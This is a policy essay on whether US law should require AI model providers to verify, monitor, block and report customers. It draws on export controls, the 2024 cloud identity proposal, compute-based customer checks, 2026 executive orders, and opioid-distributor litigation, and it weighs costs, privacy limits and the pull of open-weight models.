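US sanctions bar American companies from dealing with people and organisations on the Treasury's blocked list, and with most customers in a few embargoed places. No general rule specifies how a provider must check its customers. But a company can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know who the customer was, and the Treasury considers the quality of the company's checks when setting the amount. A provider therefore has good reason to compare its customers and their owners with the list, though it can't do this for end users whose names it doesn't know.

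Export law has traditionally required less. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS took the same view of letting a foreigner use software on an American server without receiving the code. By that reasoning, answering an API request from abroad is not an export either.

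The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this position for chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and linked data centres count together. Data centres that were already providing this much have 90 days to get a licence.

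The rule works only if somebody finds out who owns the companies using a data centre, but it does not require a model provider to check its API customers. A provider that runs its own data centres may also have to ask its lawyers whether answering a Chinese-owned customer's requests counts as providing computing "to or for" that customer. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) makes some chip licences depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent is based. OpenAI's published list of what a business should prepare for verification does not include owners' names, so that check alone might not show who owns a customer.

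The House has also passed a bill on rented chips, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the vendor Introl. This bill, too, covers access to computing power, not what a customer asks a model to do.

### The cloud proposal of 2024

The US government has come closest to requiring general customer checks with a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 for "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented servers, storage and networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign attackers rent American servers, use them briefly and move on before investigators can trace them. The attackers also buy through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are.

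The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, reproduced in AGORA, would require cloud companies to verify foreign customers and anyone who owns at least 25% of them. The companies would record names, addresses, payment details and the network addresses customers used, and keep these records for at least two years after an account closed. Foreign resellers would have to do the same. The rule would also cover free trials, which matters because free credits pay for many of the proxy services that resell Claude.

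The duty covers only foreign customers, but a company can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone. The text therefore requires "reasonable due diligence" on customers who say they are American.

An ordinary model API would probably fall outside the rule. Under the definition, customers must be able to run software that is "not predefined", and someone who sends questions to Claude or GPT is using a model the provider has already set up. If a provider also lets customers run their own code on its servers, the rule might cover that part of its business. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition had no coherent scope and that the rule did not account for how little some providers can learn about their customers.

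ITIF, a technology policy think tank, doubted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that identity checks would stop the most capable attackers. It cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that hid in American networks by using valid accounts. An identity check on such an account, or on a stolen API key, identifies the legitimate owner. ITIF also feared that the paperwork would take staff away from finding attacks. Its argument is strong for spies but weaker for ordinary criminals, who may give up or make mistakes when a provider asks for documents, though neither side had measured how many would.

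Under the proposal, a provider with a good enough programme for deterring abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred this approach and asked the government to work out what the rules would cost small businesses.

The rule has not advanced since comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists its status as "processing consultation". In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the proposal's AI provisions, which would have required cloud companies to report foreigners who trained powerful models. The revocation left in place a 2021 order on verifying foreign cloud customers, which he had signed in his first term.

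### Checking the people who rent chips

A few months earlier, Egan and Heim (2023) had suggested a more targeted approach in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Cloud companies would verify only customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. They proposed setting the first threshold at about the amount used to train GPT-4.

Cloud companies can measure how much computing a customer uses without looking at the customer's data, because they charge by the chip-hour. For example, 10,000 chips rented for 90 days, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat more than the usual estimate for training GPT-4. The cloud company would verify the customer and its owners before the customer crossed the threshold, ask what the computing was for, and tell the government if the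 customer matched a high-risk profile. A customer might split the work among several cloud companies, so Egan and Heim wanted the companies to share information, though they warned that antitrust law might be an obstacle.

The scheme was meant for a handful of customers spending tens of millions of dollars each. A model provider may have a million customers, and the dangerous ones may be small. One of the ShinyHunters intrusions took about three hours, and a person seeking help with a pathogen might need only a few dozen answers. Computing power is a fair measure of whether someone is building a frontier model, but it reveals little about what someone does with an existing one. Egan and Heim's proposal covered training models but not running them.

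Checks on chip renters could therefore find a lab secretly training a dangerous model, while checks on model customers might find a criminal using one. To find the criminal, a model provider has to look at the content of requests, which raises the problems of privacy and false positives that Egan and Heim could avoid.

They also point out that banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade after 1972. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A similar law for AI providers might also have little effect until someone enforced it.

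### The orders of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Reddy describes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework through which developers could submit models before release. The government can have access to submitted models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in a May draft. A clause quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

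The order is mainly about models, but one part concerns customers. Developers can work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize AI-enabled computer crime, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes, but this duty falls on prosecutors rather than providers.

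Ten days later the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic disabled both for every customer, as DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare (October 2026).

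A provider can limit a ban on foreign users to those users only if it knows who is foreign. It might know that an API customer is a company in Ohio, but not whether the company's subscribers are Americans. If it can't find out quickly, it has to cut off everyone, including Americans the ban wasn't meant to affect. Customer checks are usually a burden on honest customers, but in this case better checks might have kept some of them connected.

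On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Critics on both left and right called this de facto licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime.

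Secrecy makes this a poor way to control misuse. Honest companies can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the government is choosing customers for safety or for some other reason. Government vetting before release also doesn't detect a trusted customer who later misuses the model.

### Punishing the labs that copy models

Proposals on illicit distillation mostly target the labs that do it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends starting with the Entity List, which restricts a foreign organisation's access to American goods and technology. The government needs only "reasonable cause", based on specific facts, to add a company. If the distillation continued, the president could impose sanctions on the people and proxy services involved, and then on the labs.

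BIS put the Chinese lab Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, yet Anthropic has since accused Zhipu of copying its models. This suggests that a listing alone does not deter everyone. Full sanctions would be harsher, but they would also put more pressure on model providers, who could be liable for serving a blocked lab even if it had tricked them into selling it access through fake accounts.

Lawsuits and prosecutions are less certain. Nobody has settled whether a model's answers are trade secrets, and an American court would struggle to reach defendants in China. An article in Just Security argues that computer-fraud law fits better because the labs used false credentials. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, urged Congress to criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service. Such a law would need careful limits to avoid criminalizing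 a student who saves too many answers to train a small research model.

### Suing the supplier afterwards

Legislators could also let providers design their own checks and let victims sue if the checks were careless. This may give providers little guidance, as the opioid litigation in West Virginia shows. The city of Huntington and surrounding Cabell County sued AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson in 2017, arguing that the flood of pills was a public nuisance. After a ten-week trial in 2021, Judge David Faber ruled for the companies in 2022.

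In October 2025 a federal appeals court sent the case back, rejecting Faber's view that West Virginia's nuisance law could not cover the distribution of opioids. The local governments' lawyer, Paul Farrell, told Faber that the appeals court had also agreed with the DEA that distributors must block suspicious orders, and that Faber had to look at the evidence through a "different lens". The companies replied that the evidence was the same.

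Faber ruled for the distributors again, as Jenkins reported on 19 November 2026 in *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors*. Faber found that doctors acting in good faith had prescribed too many opioids because medical standards encouraged it. He also found that pharmacies ordered enough to fill those prescriptions and that the distributors saw only the bulk orders. He concluded that the plaintiffs had not proved that illegal prescribing accounted for the pills, or that the distributors acted unreasonably.

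He also thought the plaintiffs relied too heavily on the number of pills. Beck (2026), in *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules*, quotes him saying their theory was essentially that the volume was "in and of itself unreasonable". Farrell plans to appeal. More than nine years after the lawsuit began, the two communities have won nothing, while the same three companies agreed in their 2022 national settlement to pay up to $21 billion to other governments. With results this different, a supplier would struggle to predict what its carelessness would cost.

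An AI provider that keeps its logs couldn't rely on all of Faber's reasoning, because it can read exactly what a customer asked for. A provider with zero data retention is closer to the distributor's position. If courts hold companies responsible only for the misuse they saw, companies that avoid looking for it will face less liability.

A regulator can act without proving who was hurt. The DEA revoked Masters' registration because the company did not report and stop suspicious orders, and the agency did not have to trace any tablet to an overdose. Proving harm would be even harder with AI, since a criminal may combine answers from three models with advice from a forum. Legislators who want providers to take specific precautions should write them down in advance, and perhaps let victims sue providers that ignore them.

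### Four duties a law could impose

| Duty | Main cost | Likely failure | Who can bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify customers who want risky capabilities | Documents, staff time and delays for honest users | Criminals use stolen accounts or borrowed identities | Most providers, since the cost rises with the number of customers |
| Run a reasonable monitoring programme | Software, reviewers and stored data | A programme that looks good on paper and finds little | Large providers easily, small ones with outside help |
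| Stop flagged use | Lost sales and broken products | Providers flag less, or cut off honest customers | Most can block a request, but few small firms can afford a mistaken ban |
| Report misuse | Investigations, legal risk and a government office to read the reports | Too many weak reports | Most, if the law covers only serious and uncommon cases |

Verifying customers is cheap if the law requires it only for a few capabilities. Suppose a business check costs $50. A provider with a million customers would pay $50 million to check them all, but $500,000 to check only the 10,000 who want advanced hacking or biology tools. A small provider with 200 such customers would pay $10,000. The hard part is defining the capabilities. A list of particular models would be out of date within months, so the law should describe what a model can do and let a regulator update the tests for those capabilities.

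A reseller would have to verify its own customers before selling them these capabilities, because the provider doesn't know who they are. The 2024 cloud proposal would let a company that only resells cloud services adopt its supplier's identification programme by agreement. An AI law could allow the same, so that a three-person reseller doesn't have to write its own programme. A reseller that can't meet the standard could still sell ordinary models.

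Monitoring costs small companies relatively more. A startup with $2 million in revenue that hires two reviewers at $125,000 each spends 12.5% of its revenue on them and still has nobody on duty most nights. A provider with $5 billion in revenue could hire 200 reviewers at the same salary for 0.5% of its revenue. Small providers will therefore need to share reviewers or buy monitoring from a larger company. Exempting them completely would be risky because a small company can host a capable open-weight model. Findley and colleagues found that a criminal needs only one careless seller.

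"Reasonable" is a vague standard, and the drug distributors spent years arguing about a similar one. A regulator could make it clearer by requiring providers to record every threshold change in writing, test their monitoring on known misusers and review samples from below the threshold. A provider that did this honestly should have some protection when it misses a criminal. The regulator would still have to inspect the results, because TD Bank's programme had rules, reports and committees and still failed.

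**A duty to stop flagged use** needs the most careful wording. If it applied to every alert, as the drug rule does in the Masters case, a provider would have a strong incentive to make its detector less sensitive. The duty should normally begin when a reviewer has confirmed the misuse. A narrower duty could apply before review to requests for help with mass-casualty weapons, where the provider can refuse to answer without closing the account.

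A small provider can block a request about as easily as a large one, but closing an account may hurt the small provider badly. If it has five customers of equal size, banning one cuts its revenue by 20%. A mistaken ban could also destroy the customer's business. The law should therefore pair the duty to stop with a right to a quick appeal. A reseller also needs a chance to remove a bad customer before its supplier cuts off all of its customers, unless the harm is immediate.

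**Reporting** requires money from the government too. Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that American financial firms spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. The government's proposed 2024 budget for FinCEN, the agency that collects their reports, was $229 million. The industry figure is roughly 180 times larger, though it is for a different year and covers much more than reporting. Congress should not require AI providers to send reports until it has funded an agency to read them.

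The reporting duty should start with imminent violence, serious weapons work and major computer intrusions. These cases are uncommon enough for a small provider to handle, especially if the law gives it a simple form and protects it from lawsuits over honest mistakes. A reseller could send its report through the provider, which can check whether the same person appears elsewhere.

### Limits on monitoring

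A legal duty to monitor could also weaken prosecutions that rely on what the monitoring finds. Under the Fourth Amendment, the US government generally needs a warrant to search people's private messages, but a company can search its own systems for its own reasons without one. If a law forces the company to search, a court may decide that it was acting for the government, and prosecutors could be barred from using the evidence.

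Congress dealt with this problem in its law on child sexual abuse material, which requires providers to report material they know about but says they don't have to look for it. A similar law for AI would let providers choose not to look for misuse, which defeats part of the purpose. A compromise might be to require a general safety programme but let the provider decide which searches to run, though courts have not tested this for AI conversations.

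Banks face less of a problem because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records. In 2018 it refused to extend that reasoning to long-term records of a mobile phone's location. Conversations with a model can reveal far more than a bank statement, so a court might well protect them too.

European data protection law applies to the content of conversations as well as the customer file. A provider needs a lawful reason to process personal data and should keep no more than it needs. With some exceptions, it can't let software alone make decisions that seriously affect a person, which supports human review before a provider permanently bans an individual. As Javadi and colleagues suggested, an explicit duty to monitor could provide the lawful reason for processing the data, but it would not justify keeping every conversation for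 years.

When the Commerce Department asked for early comments on its cloud rule, some commenters worried that it would conflict with European and Californian privacy law, while others wanted American police to get easier access to the records of companies that register website names. An AI law could draw both responses, so it should say how long providers keep identity files and flagged conversations, who can demand them, and whether officials may use them for unrelated investigations. Otherwise, officials could search for protesters or immigrants with a system built to find people designing weapons.

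### Users who move to open-weight models

The most common practical objection to all these duties is that misusers will download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Some already do, including the consultant whose surveillance system in Mali kept running on local models after Anthropic's ban. Honest customers would still have to fill in forms, and some foreign customers might move to providers in countries with fewer rules, a risk commenters raised about the Commerce Department's cloud proposal.

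This objection is strongest for simple misuse. Writing a convincing fraudulent email does not require the best model, so a law requiring identity checks for it would mostly inconvenience people. The objection is weaker for difficult cyberattacks or biological work, because companies still sell the most capable models mainly through APIs. Just Security reports that Chinese models, which include many of the leading open-weight ones, have lagged behind American frontier models by about seven months on average since 2023.

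If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, defenders can use the seven months before anyone can download an equally good model to find and repair many of those flaws. To take advantage of this time, a law should require regular reviews of its list of risky capabilities. The regulator should remove a capability from the list once a free model can do the same thing about as well, because verifying API customers for it then protects very little.

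Running a large model also takes expensive hardware. Many people who want to use an open-weight model will rent chips or buy access from a company that hosts it, and both kinds of supplier could have duties of their own. Someone who owns enough chips can avoid these suppliers, but most small-time criminals don't.

The gap depends partly on monitoring. If a lab can copy a frontier model through thousands of fake accounts and then release the result for anyone to download, the gap shrinks. Just Security also warns that a copied model may lose the original's safeguards. Nobody outside the labs knows how much of their progress comes from distillation, but a provider that catches it early may keep all its other checks useful for longer.
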